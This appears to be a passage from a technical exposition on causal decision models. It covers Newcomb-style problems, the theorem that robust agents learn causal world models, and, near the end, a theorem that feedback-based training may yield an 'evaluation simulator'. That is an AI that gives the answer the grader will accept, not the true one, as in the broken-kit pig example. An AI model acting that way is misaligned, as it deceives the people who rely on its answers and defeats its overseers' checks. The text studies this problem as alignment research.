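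Agents who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both boxes nearly always leave with $1,000. But the boxes are already filled when the agent chooses, so taking both brings $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box holds.

An ordinary CID for this problem would be D → U ← P, where P is the prediction. P has no parents, so its table has one row, which gives a single probability that the box is full. No single probability is correct, because it is 0.99 if the agent's policy is to one-box and 0.01 if it is to two-box. An arrow D → P would give the table two rows, but it would also imply that forcing the agent's choice at the last moment could change the earlier prediction. An arrow P → D would be wrong too, since the agent cannot see the prediction.

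### Turning the tables into variables

MacDermott and colleagues draw the problem as a mechanised causal graph. Each variable in such a graph has an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value is the variable's CPD. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule, so this is the policy node Π under another name. Write M for the mechanism of the prediction. (The mechanism of U plays no part here, so the drawing omits it.)

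```
Π ────> M ────> P
│               │
v               v
D ────────────> U
```

This diagram adds the arrow Π → M because the predictor studies the agent, so the agent's rule affects the table that generates the prediction. P still does not descend from D, so forcing the agent's choice would not change it. But the path Π → M → P is active, so the probability of a full box changes with the policy. The earlier d-separation proof of policy-invariance no longer applies, because it relied on every path out of Π starting with Π → D.

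Hammond and colleagues call a graph with no arrows between mechanisms an independent mechanised graph. The theorem holds for these graphs. They also allow graphs with arrows between mechanisms, but only into decision rules, because players choose their rules based on the game and each other's rules. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) makes the same restriction. MacDermott and colleagues let an arrow run from a decision rule to the mechanism of a chance variable.

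### Three ways to calculate expected utility

Three decision theories, each with its own formula, give different advice in problems like this one.

| Theory | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Evidential (EDT) | E[U \| D = d, pa_D] |
| Causal (CDT) | E[U \| do(D = d), pa_D] |
| Functional (FDT) | E[U \| do(Π = π)] |

EDT conditions on the act, CDT intervenes on the act, and FDT intervenes on the decision rule. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant, so pa_D can be omitted.

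Under EDT, one-boxing is evidence that the agent has a one-boxing rule, and so that the predictor foresaw it. The expected utilities are

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under CDT, the intervention cuts the arrow Π → D, so the choice gives no evidence about the rule, and the box is full with the same probability p either way. The expected payoff is 1,000,000p dollars for one-boxing and 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars for two-boxing, so taking both boxes gains 1,000 dollars whatever p is. An agent who is sure of being a two-boxer compares 10,000 dollars with 11,000, and one who is sure of being a one-boxer compares 990,000 with 991,000.

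FDT sets Π, which changes both the act and the prediction. The figures are the same as under EDT, 990,000 and 11,000, but they are calculated by following the arrows forwards from Π, whereas EDT infers the rule backwards from the act.

EDT's calculation works only while the agent is unsure which rule it has. Once the agent knows Π, its act gives no further evidence about the prediction. EDT therefore needs a probability distribution over the agent's own choices, which an influence diagram deliberately leaves out. MacDermott and colleagues stress that, for this reason, their models are not influence diagrams. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, object that EDT's advice then depends on what the agent already expects to do. An agent who is certain that it will two-box cannot condition on one-boxing.

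The predictor needn't be anything like 99% accurate for the theories to disagree. With accuracy R, one-boxing has the higher expected utility under EDT if

1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

which means R above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, builds a defence of CDT on this low threshold, because ordinary statistics could produce a predictor that good.

### When randomising helps

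A predictor that reads the agent's rule has to do something about stochastic rules. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a learning agent against a predictor of accuracy α. If the agent's policy is to one-box with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

This expected utility is linear in p, so some deterministic policy is still optimal. In the experiment, two-boxing was best for α below 0.55, and the agent consistently found the best policy. The formula gives this threshold when the large prize is ten times the small one.

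With other predictors, the result that some deterministic policy is always optimal can fail. Suppose the predictor knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing and fills the box whenever p is at least one half. An agent that decides by flipping a fair coin then earns $1,000,500 on average, more than under either deterministic rule. Neal gives a subtler case, in which the predictor simulates the agent three times and predicts the majority choice. If the agent and each simulation independently one-box with probability p, the best p is about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than certain one-boxing. The earlier proof treated everything except the decision rule as fixed, which made expected utility linear in the rule. Here the probability that the box is full also depends on the rule, and the dependence is nonlinear.

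### Transparent boxes

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing, which adds the information link P → D. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the thousand behind if it saw that box full. The agent has two contexts, so it has four deterministic rules.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected utility of the rule |
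|---|---|---|
| one-box | two-box | 990,010 |
| one-box | one-box | 990,000 |
| two-box | two-box | 11,000 |
| two-box | one-box | 10,010 |

FDT chooses the rule in the top row. But an agent who is looking at a full box, and who conditions on that, compares 1,000,000 dollars for one box with 1,001,000 for both. EDT and CDT both condition on what the agent sees, so both recommend two-boxing. (One sentence in MacDermott and colleagues' discussion has CDT one-boxing here. That is a slip, and their table of results has it right.)

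In an ordinary diagram with one decision, planning ahead and deciding after the observation lead to the same rule. Here they lead to different rules because the policy's row for a full box affects how often the agent sees a full box. The breeder with the attentive buyer is in a similar position. After a positive test, treating the pig is worth about 69 kroner more than leaving it untreated, and the premium is only 20, so treatment looks right even if it means the buyer has withheld the premium. A breeder who would reason that way earns 822.7 kroner per pig instead of 831.

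MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's approach "updateless". The agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and ignores its current observation when comparing rules. Choosing a rule is not enough by itself because, given that the box is full, the rule "two-box if full" still earns 1,000 dollars more than "one-box if full".

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if she predicts that they will pay her 1,000 dollars on arrival. If the rescue is worth 1,000,000 dollars, paying her corresponds to leaving the thousand in its box. Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, perhaps because not paying her also feels like a betrayal.

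The predictor has to forecast how the agent would respond to a full box. If it forecast only the agent's choice, an agent could make every prediction wrong by one-boxing only when the box is empty, so no predictor could be 99% accurate about it. The graph would also contain a cycle, because the prediction and the decision would depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this cycle by making accurate predictions depend on the decision rule.

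### Two agents with the same code

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents run identical source code and choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

CDT recommends defecting, because the twin's choice is fixed and defecting adds 1,000 dollars either way. EDT recommends cooperating, because cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates too.

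Whether the agent should cooperate or defect depends on what intervening on its rule changes. If the intervention changes only the compiled program on one agent's machine, the source code is a common cause of two separate rules, and the agent should defect. If it changes what the source code compiles to wherever it runs, the twin's rule changes too, and the agent should cooperate. FDT uses this second, "logical" notion of causation. MacDermott and colleagues use "updateless CDT" for a theory that chooses rules but keeps the first, physical notion.

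| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

### The arguments for each theory

Neal defends CDT by asking how a real predictor would work. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where a predictor reaches 80% accuracy, perhaps by using church membership lists or library loans. He thinks an agent who knew exactly how books or religion had shaped their own choice and their neighbours' would see that taking both boxes is right. Since taking both boxes is right under every possible explanation, it should also be right for someone who doesn't know the explanation.

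In a related argument, a gene explains the predictor's success, and the agent can pay 500 dollars to learn which variant they carry. If they would take both boxes after either result, they may as well take both now and save the fee. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that the test changes the problem. The agent's choice is evidence of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so different choices can be rational at the two times. Neal's argument is strong against someone who already accepts that causes are what matter, but that is what the two sides dispute.

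Neal accepts one-boxing when the predictor is nearly perfect. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that the simulated agent would be conscious and unable to tell that it was simulated. An agent with an even chance of being the simulation loses 1,000 dollars by one-boxing if it is real, but secures 1,000,000 dollars for the real agent if it is simulated. The average gain is 499,500 dollars, so even CDT recommends one-boxing. This argument relies on a contested view of consciousness and assumes that the simulated agent cares what the real one receives. In the terms of the previous section, the agent applies one rule at two decision points it cannot tell apart, and its choice at one of them causally affects what is in the box.

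EDT's supporters can point out that one-boxers earn more on average, and that the calculation requires only records of what similar agents chose and received, with no causal model. But EDT also acts on correlations that the agent would do better to ignore. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for 1,000 dollars only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner will refuse. For someone holding the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound, so EDT pays. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites. A policy of paying only means that the letter comes when the house is sound, and it costs the homeowner 1,000 dollars each time. CDT and FDT both refuse to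 pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent gets the best results across all these problems without needing to bind itself in advance. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators working on the same sum, and say it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. They reject the claim that two-boxing is better "whatever is in the box", because holding the contents fixed while varying the choice is already CDT's way of comparing options. An FDT agent does not treat every correlation like this. If a lesion caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, an FDT agent would smoke, because the lesion does not respond to the agent's reasoning.

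FDT's weak point is its graph, because nobody has a general method for finding out what else would change if an algorithm gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues agree that FDT agents cannot yet learn what they need to know, even in principle. Neal adds a dilemma about the town. If FDT agents two-box against a predictor who uses only library loans, they end up as poor as CDT agents. If they one-box, FDT requires the assumption that an agent's reasoning determines what earlier participants did.

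### What the predictor is responding to

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) draws a graph in which the agent's decision theory, such as EDT or CDT, replaces its decision rule as the variable that influences the prediction. Background factors such as age, sex and education can also influence the prediction, the theory and the choice. Sjölander then asks which theory would earn people the most if a policymaker could impose it on everybody, say through education.

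Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing when everyone follows CDT than when everyone follows EDT. Assuming that people's beliefs are accurate and that EDT's followers one-box, EDT's advantage in dollars is

1,000,000Δ − 1,000

so CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, imposing a theory changes none of these. Δ is then 0 and CDT wins by 1,000 dollars. If it reads eye movements or brain activity that reflect how the agent reasons, Δ could be close to 1. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph, where the rule determines the prediction's accuracy directly, the corresponding difference is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the advantage is 979,000 dollars, the gap between 990,000 and 11,000.

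Sjölander also assumes that two theories that always recommend the same act lead to the same predictions. A theory then affects the prediction only through the rule it produces, so the two graphs disagree less than they seem to. An advantage of Sjölander's graph is that it leaves open how strongly the rule affects the prediction. A record of 99% accuracy is not enough to determine this, because it could result from the rule's effect on the prediction or from common causes of both. To measure the effect, one would have to assign rules to people at random before the predictor examines them, then check whether the predictions change with the assigned rules.

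### What an ordinary diagram assumes, and how to redraw it

In a problem with one decision, the three theories agree if Π has an arrow only to D. Once we know all the observations, conditioning on an act and intervening on it give the same expected utility, and choosing the best act in each context gives the best rule. We therefore don't have to choose among the theories when we use an ordinary CID. But if someone draws Newcomb's problem as an ordinary CID anyway, the table for P stays fixed and two-boxing is optimal, as it is under CDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) likewise notes that AI systems use CDT implicitly when they rely on "decision networks", another name for influence diagrams.

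One remedy is to make the policy itself the decision, as in the earlier diagram that treated a whole process as one choice. The breeder's new decision has the four rules as its options, and arrows run from it to the treatment and the premium. The premium now descends from a decision, so the theorem no longer wrongly implies that its probability is fixed. The best of the four options is "never", at 831 kroner. However, the breeder can no longer work out the best act for each test result separately. If the breeder may randomise, the options must also include stochastic rules, along with the buyer's response to each.

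This diagram represents a choice made before the buyer or predictor forms a view. Under CDT, one-boxing is also the right choice at that stage, because a binding commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. The redrawn diagram doesn't settle what an uncommitted agent should do once the contents of the boxes are fixed.

If whatever responds to the policy has its own aims, it can be a second agent with its own decision, like the firm in the job-market game described earlier. Hammond and colleagues consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery, it learns nothing from a worker's education, so it hires everyone and the average worker gets 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, and keeps its hiring rule from the equilibrium in which only hard workers attend, it rejects a fifth of the workers who did not attend, and the average falls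 to 3.75.

Before redrawing the diagram, it is worth checking that the response is to the policy rather than to each decision. If the buyer tested each pig for traces of the drug and paid the premium on every untreated one, an ordinary arrow from D to the premium would be enough. "Direct" would then earn 822.7 + 0.83 × 20 = 839.3 kroner and again beat "never", which earns 831.

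## Optimal policies when the environment changes

Whether a policy is optimal depends on the tables in the diagram. "Direct" is the breeder's best rule if 10% of pigs are ill at the visit and the test has its usual error rates. If one of those tables changes, the rule may no longer be the best.

If the test kit jams and always reads positive, like the doctored kit described earlier, "direct" earns 802 kroner, while treating no pigs would earn 811. Its regret, measured against the best rule for the changed environment, therefore rises from 0 to 9 kroner. If the kit always reads negative instead, "direct" treats no pigs, which is the best response to a useless test, so its regret stays at zero.

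| Change | Best rule | Best expected utility | "Direct" earns | Regret of "direct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | direct | 822.7 | 822.7 | 0 |
| kit jams on positive | never or reverse | 811.0 | 802.0 | 9.0 |
| kit jams on negative | never or direct | 811.0 | 811.0 | 0 |
| kit's two readings swapped | reverse | 822.7 | 790.3 | 32.4 |
| 60% of pigs ill at the visit | always | 662.0 | 651.2 | 10.8 |

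In the last row, a quarter of the pigs that test negative are ill, which is enough to make treating them worthwhile. With a smaller outbreak, "Direct" would have remained optimal, as it does whenever between about 2% and 43% of pigs are ill at the visit.

### Agents as maps from environments to policies

No single rule is best in all five rows, but a breeder who hears about the change can switch rules. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every change in the environment. Richens and Everitt call such a map a policy oracle. The column of best rules above is part of one. An agent is robustly capable if the policy it assigns to each changed environment is optimal there. Richens and Everitt also use a weaker standard, which allows regret up to a bound δ in each environment.

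These definitions allow the agent to find its policies by any method, such as calculating them from a model, retraining after each change, or looking them up in a list. They assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this assumption makes their result stronger, because an agent that can cope without this information could also cope with it by ignoring it. Any knowledge required for the easier task, in which the agent knows the change, is therefore also required for the harder one.

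*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) studies how an agent can plan when its environment may change. It models the environment as a POMDP, a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the state and the possible changes, and uses it to plan. The paper proves that, over a finite horizon, the best attainable value is a piecewise linear and convex function of those probabilities, so standard POMDP planning methods can still exploit this structure.

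The pig problem shows where that shape comes from. Suppose the kit's readings are swapped with probability s, and the breeder cannot check. Each fixed rule then has an expected utility that is a straight line in s:

- direct: 822.7 − 32.4s
- never: 811
- always: 802
- reverse: 790.3 + 32.4s

The highest line at each value of s gives the best attainable value. The breeder should use "direct" if s is below 0.36, "never" if it is between 0.36 and 0.64, and "reverse" if it is above 0.64.

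### What a robust agent's choices reveal

The breeder switches away from "direct" at s = 11.7/32.4, a value that depends on how common the disease is and how accurate the kit is. Someone who knew the payoffs and saw where the breeder switched would therefore learn something about the probability tables. Richens and Everitt prove that the whole causal model upstream of utility can almost always be recovered from enough switches of this kind.

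They consider diagrams with one decision and one utility variable, and make two main assumptions:

- **The task is unmediated.** The decision affects utility directly, but affects nothing else that goes on to affect utility.
- **The task is domain dependent.** No single policy is optimal for every distribution of the chance variables.

They also assume that the chance variables include all common causes, and that whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function.

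The breeder's problem is mediated, because the injection changes the pig's later health and so its price. Now suppose a vet sees the test result and declares the pig ill or healthy, earning 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. This task is unmediated, because the diagnosis has no effect on the pig.

```
H₁ ────> T ─ ─ ─> D
│                 │
└─────> U <───────┘
```

The changes in the theorem are mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention replaces each value of a variable with a value that depends only on the old one, as when someone jams the kit or swaps its readings. A mixture picks one of several such interventions at random. Infecting the pig with probability 5/9 and otherwise leaving it alone raises the share of ill pigs from 10% to 60%. Richens and Everitt use these changes because they make sense whichever way the arrows point, whereas making the test respond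 differently to the disease would create a cycle if the test caused the disease. They also count hiding an observation from the agent as a local intervention, although this changes the decision's inputs rather than the value of a chance variable.

Suppose an agent gives an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. The theorem is that, for almost all diagrams satisfying the assumptions, these policies determine the graph over the ancestors of utility and the probability tables of all the chance variables in that graph.

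### Finding the point where the choice switches

The idea of the proof can be seen in a case where the vet can't see the test result. Since 90% of pigs are healthy, the vet says "healthy". If someone infects the pig and the vet knows this, the vet says "ill". Suppose instead that the pig is left alone with probability q and infected with probability 1 − q. It is then healthy with probability 0.9q, so the vet switches from "ill" to "healthy" when 0.9q reaches one half, at q = 5/9. An observer who didn't know the 0.9 could find the switching point by trying many values of q, and then calculate the share of healthy pigs as 1/(2q) = 0.9.

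Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws q at random between 0 and 1 many times. The share of draws in which the agent makes the choice that is best below the switching point, here "ill", is an estimate of that point. In general, the switch comes at

q = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₀)

Here Δ₀ is the advantage of that choice over its rival when interventions fix every chance variable, and Δ₁ is its advantage (a negative number) under the change being studied. For the vet, Δ₀ is 1 and Δ₁ is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which again gives 5/9. The observer can calculate Δ₀ from the payoffs and estimate q from behaviour, then solve for Δ₁, which depends on the unknown probabilities.

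The same trick recovers the test's error rates if the vet can see the result again. With probability q, someone makes sure the pig is healthy and lets the kit work normally. Otherwise, someone makes the pig ill and forces the kit to read positive. A vet who sees a positive result compares 0.1q, the probability of a false alarm, with 1 − q, the probability of the rigged case. The vet's best decision switches where these are equal, at q = 10/11, so the observer can infer a false alarm rate of (1 − q)/q = 0.1. Swapping "healthy" and "ill" moves the switch to q = 5/9, which gives a probability of 0.8 that an ill pig tests positive.

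These two probabilities differ, so health must be a parent of the test result. To check for an arrow from the test result to health, the observer can hide the test again and force the kit to read positive, then negative. The switching point for the pig's health is 5/9 both times, so the test result is not a parent of health. In a larger graph, the proof starts with the parents of utility and works backwards, using the tables already found. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition as an induction. To control utility, an agent must take account of how the parents of utility affect it, then how their own parents affect them, and so on.

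The breeder also needs to know the direction of the arrow, which cannot be learned from ordinary records of tests and disease. A breeder who had the arrow backwards would believe that a kit jammed on positive gives every pig a 47% chance of being ill, and would inject them all, at a loss of 9 kroner per pig. Richens and Everitt conclude that, in general, adapting a system to new conditions involves a hidden problem of causal discovery. If the training data do not determine an arrow's direction, and the best policies after some change depend on that direction, no learning method can guarantee low regret without further assumptions.

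### Imperfect agents, and the converse

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version of the result for agents with regret of at most δ. Such an agent may switch anywhere between q(1 − δ/Δ₀) and q(1 + δ/Δ₀), where q is the optimal switching point. If the vet with the hidden test has a regret bound of 0.05, the vet may switch anywhere from 0.528 to 0.583, and the observer's estimate of the share of ill pigs can range from 5% to 14%. For small δ, the errors in the recovered tables grow at most in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack arrows whose effects are weak, but it contains no false ones.

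Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can calculate an optimal policy after any soft intervention on it. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is at most proportional to the error. The calculation also works for any other utility function over the same variables. An observer who learned the model by watching the vet's diagnoses under enough changes could therefore work out the best policy for an insurer who loses ten times as much from a missed illness as from a false alarm.

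Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent must have learned a causal model of its environment. They prove that the agent's policies, taken together, determine the model. This doesn't show that there is a model inside the agent, because an enormous list of the right policies would meet the proof's conditions equally well. The proof also assumes that the agent responds well to a very large set of changes, including ones that fix every chance variable at once. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to reveal less of the model.

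Even so, the result is more informative than its best-known predecessor, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. That theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, although people often cite it as proof that every good controller must model the system it controls.

### The simulation

To test the method, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments, each with two binary chance variables, X and Y, and a binary decision made without observations. They drew the probabilities, the payoffs and the direction of the arrow between X and Y at random. The agent was a program that calculated which option was better and chose it, unless the worse option was within the regret bound, in which case it chose between the two at random.

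With a regret bound equal to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before any change, the algorithm still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments, whereas guessing the direction would be right half the time. The errors also seemed to grow less than proportionally with the bound. These results are encouraging, but the experiment used only two variables, the fewest that can have an arrow between them, and did not involve a trained system.

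The method could be useful where people can change a variable but not observe it. Richens and Everitt imagine two diseases that a doctor can cure but cannot observe directly. An observer could learn how common the diseases are, and whether one causes the other, by watching how the doctor's use of a painkiller changes after each cure.

### What "almost all" excludes

The theorem can fail for particular numbers in the tables. These exceptions have measure zero, so numbers drawn from any smooth distribution have zero probability of being an exception.

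Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a chain X → Y → U, in which Y is normally distributed with mean 0, X sets its spread, and U = D + Y. Changing X changes the spread of U but not its mean, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to respond to X, and we can learn nothing about X from its policies. The example is flawed, though, because the largest available D is best whatever the value of Y, so the task is not domain dependent and the theorem would not apply to it.

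The vet's problem provides a cleaner exception if the kit reads positive for exactly 17% of both ill and healthy pigs. The graph would still contain the arrow from health to the test, but no choice by the vet could reveal it. If the figures were 17% and 17.1%, an optimal agent's choices would reveal the arrow, but those of an agent with even a little regret might not. Exact ties may be more common in systems that people design than in random tables, since designers like round numbers and symmetry.

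### Decisions that change the environment

Most decisions worth modelling, including the breeder's, affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such cases, because they thought the unmediated assumption mainly simplified the proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves an extension, which Friedl and colleagues describe as partial.

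An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the algorithm, which uses the same switching points, and its conditions. In the paper's worked example, an agent tries to match a hidden variable and switches at q = 5/7, from which an observer can calculate a probability of 1/(2q) = 0.7. But the observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and their probability tables. In the pig example, the observer would need to know the drug's effect in advance, which is the part of the model a breeder would most want to learn. The algorithm also requires the agent to be exactly optimal, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

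The breeder's problem also fails the algorithm's requirement that no option be best for every setting of utility's other parents. Once we fix the pig's health at sale, an injection only costs money, so leaving the pig untreated is best whether it is ill or healthy. The workshop paper's opening example, in which wet grass is rewarded and using the sprinkler is penalised, seems to fail the condition for the same reason.

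The condition may be stronger than necessary. Suppose the breeder cannot see the test, and someone infects a random share of the herd. Treatment becomes worthwhile when one pig in seven is ill, which happens when the share they infect reaches one in 21. An observer who knew the drug's effects could infer from this that 10% of the pigs were ill originally.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also handle problems with several decisions. They fix the policies at all the decisions but one, then apply the algorithm to the remaining one. If the conditions hold, a single robust agent provides enough information to calculate optimal policies for the other agents too.

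### Training on some environments and acting in others

All these results assume that the utility function is known. Developers choose what to reward when they train an AI system, but they cannot be sure that the system will pursue the same thing in other environments. Friedl and colleagues study this problem for systems that answer questions. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer given what it has observed.

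Suppose an AI system sees a pig's temperature and the result from a test kit, and reports whether the pig is ill. A grader who sees only the test result rewards the answers that seem right. In training the kit is always accurate, so an honest agent and an agent that predicts the grader's opinion both report what the kit shows. Later the kit breaks and always shows a negative result, and both agents know it. The honest agent now bases its report on the pig's temperature. The other agent, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, says "healthy" every time, because the grader will agree.

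Their impossibility theorem has four conditions:

- Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training environments.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some other environment.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training environments.

The strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

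The proof compares two goals, telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator, which have the same optimal policies in the training environments. An agent that aims for agreement everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, and an indifferent strategy may output it. In environments where the evaluator errs, the two goals have different optimal policies. The policy an agent would use outside the training environments has no effect on its reward during training, as with the breeder's response to a void test reading.

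Both agents can have an accurate model of the world. Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem to show that, for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. An evaluation simulator of this kind gives false answers even though its own best guess is right. This supporting result relies on the 2024 theorem's assumptions, including a single unmediated decision and the exclusion of special cases. The impossibility theorem does not need them.

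Adding harder cases to the training set may not help. If the developers included jammed kits but the grader still trusted the readings, the grader would reward wrong answers. Friedl and colleagues prove, this time under the 2024 assumptions, that if an agent can predict the evaluator's mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Giving the grader a thermometer would fix the jammed-kit cases, but the impossibility theorem would still apply if the grader made mistakes in some environment outside training.

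Friedl and colleagues call a strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this definition, and it includes no estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Their main claim is broader than this, that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Such feedback cannot distinguish between two agents that behave identically throughout training. But a training algorithm also has tendencies, for example towards simpler solutions, and if developers knew that these favoured honest agents, the strategy would no longer be indifferent. The practical question is whether anyone can establish such a tendency without looking inside the system.

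The theorem does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal states, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools, which try to read those states, as a source of feedback. Their model is simpler than that task would be in practice. It covers only questions about the values of variables, and it assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. It also assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which they admit is too optimistic.
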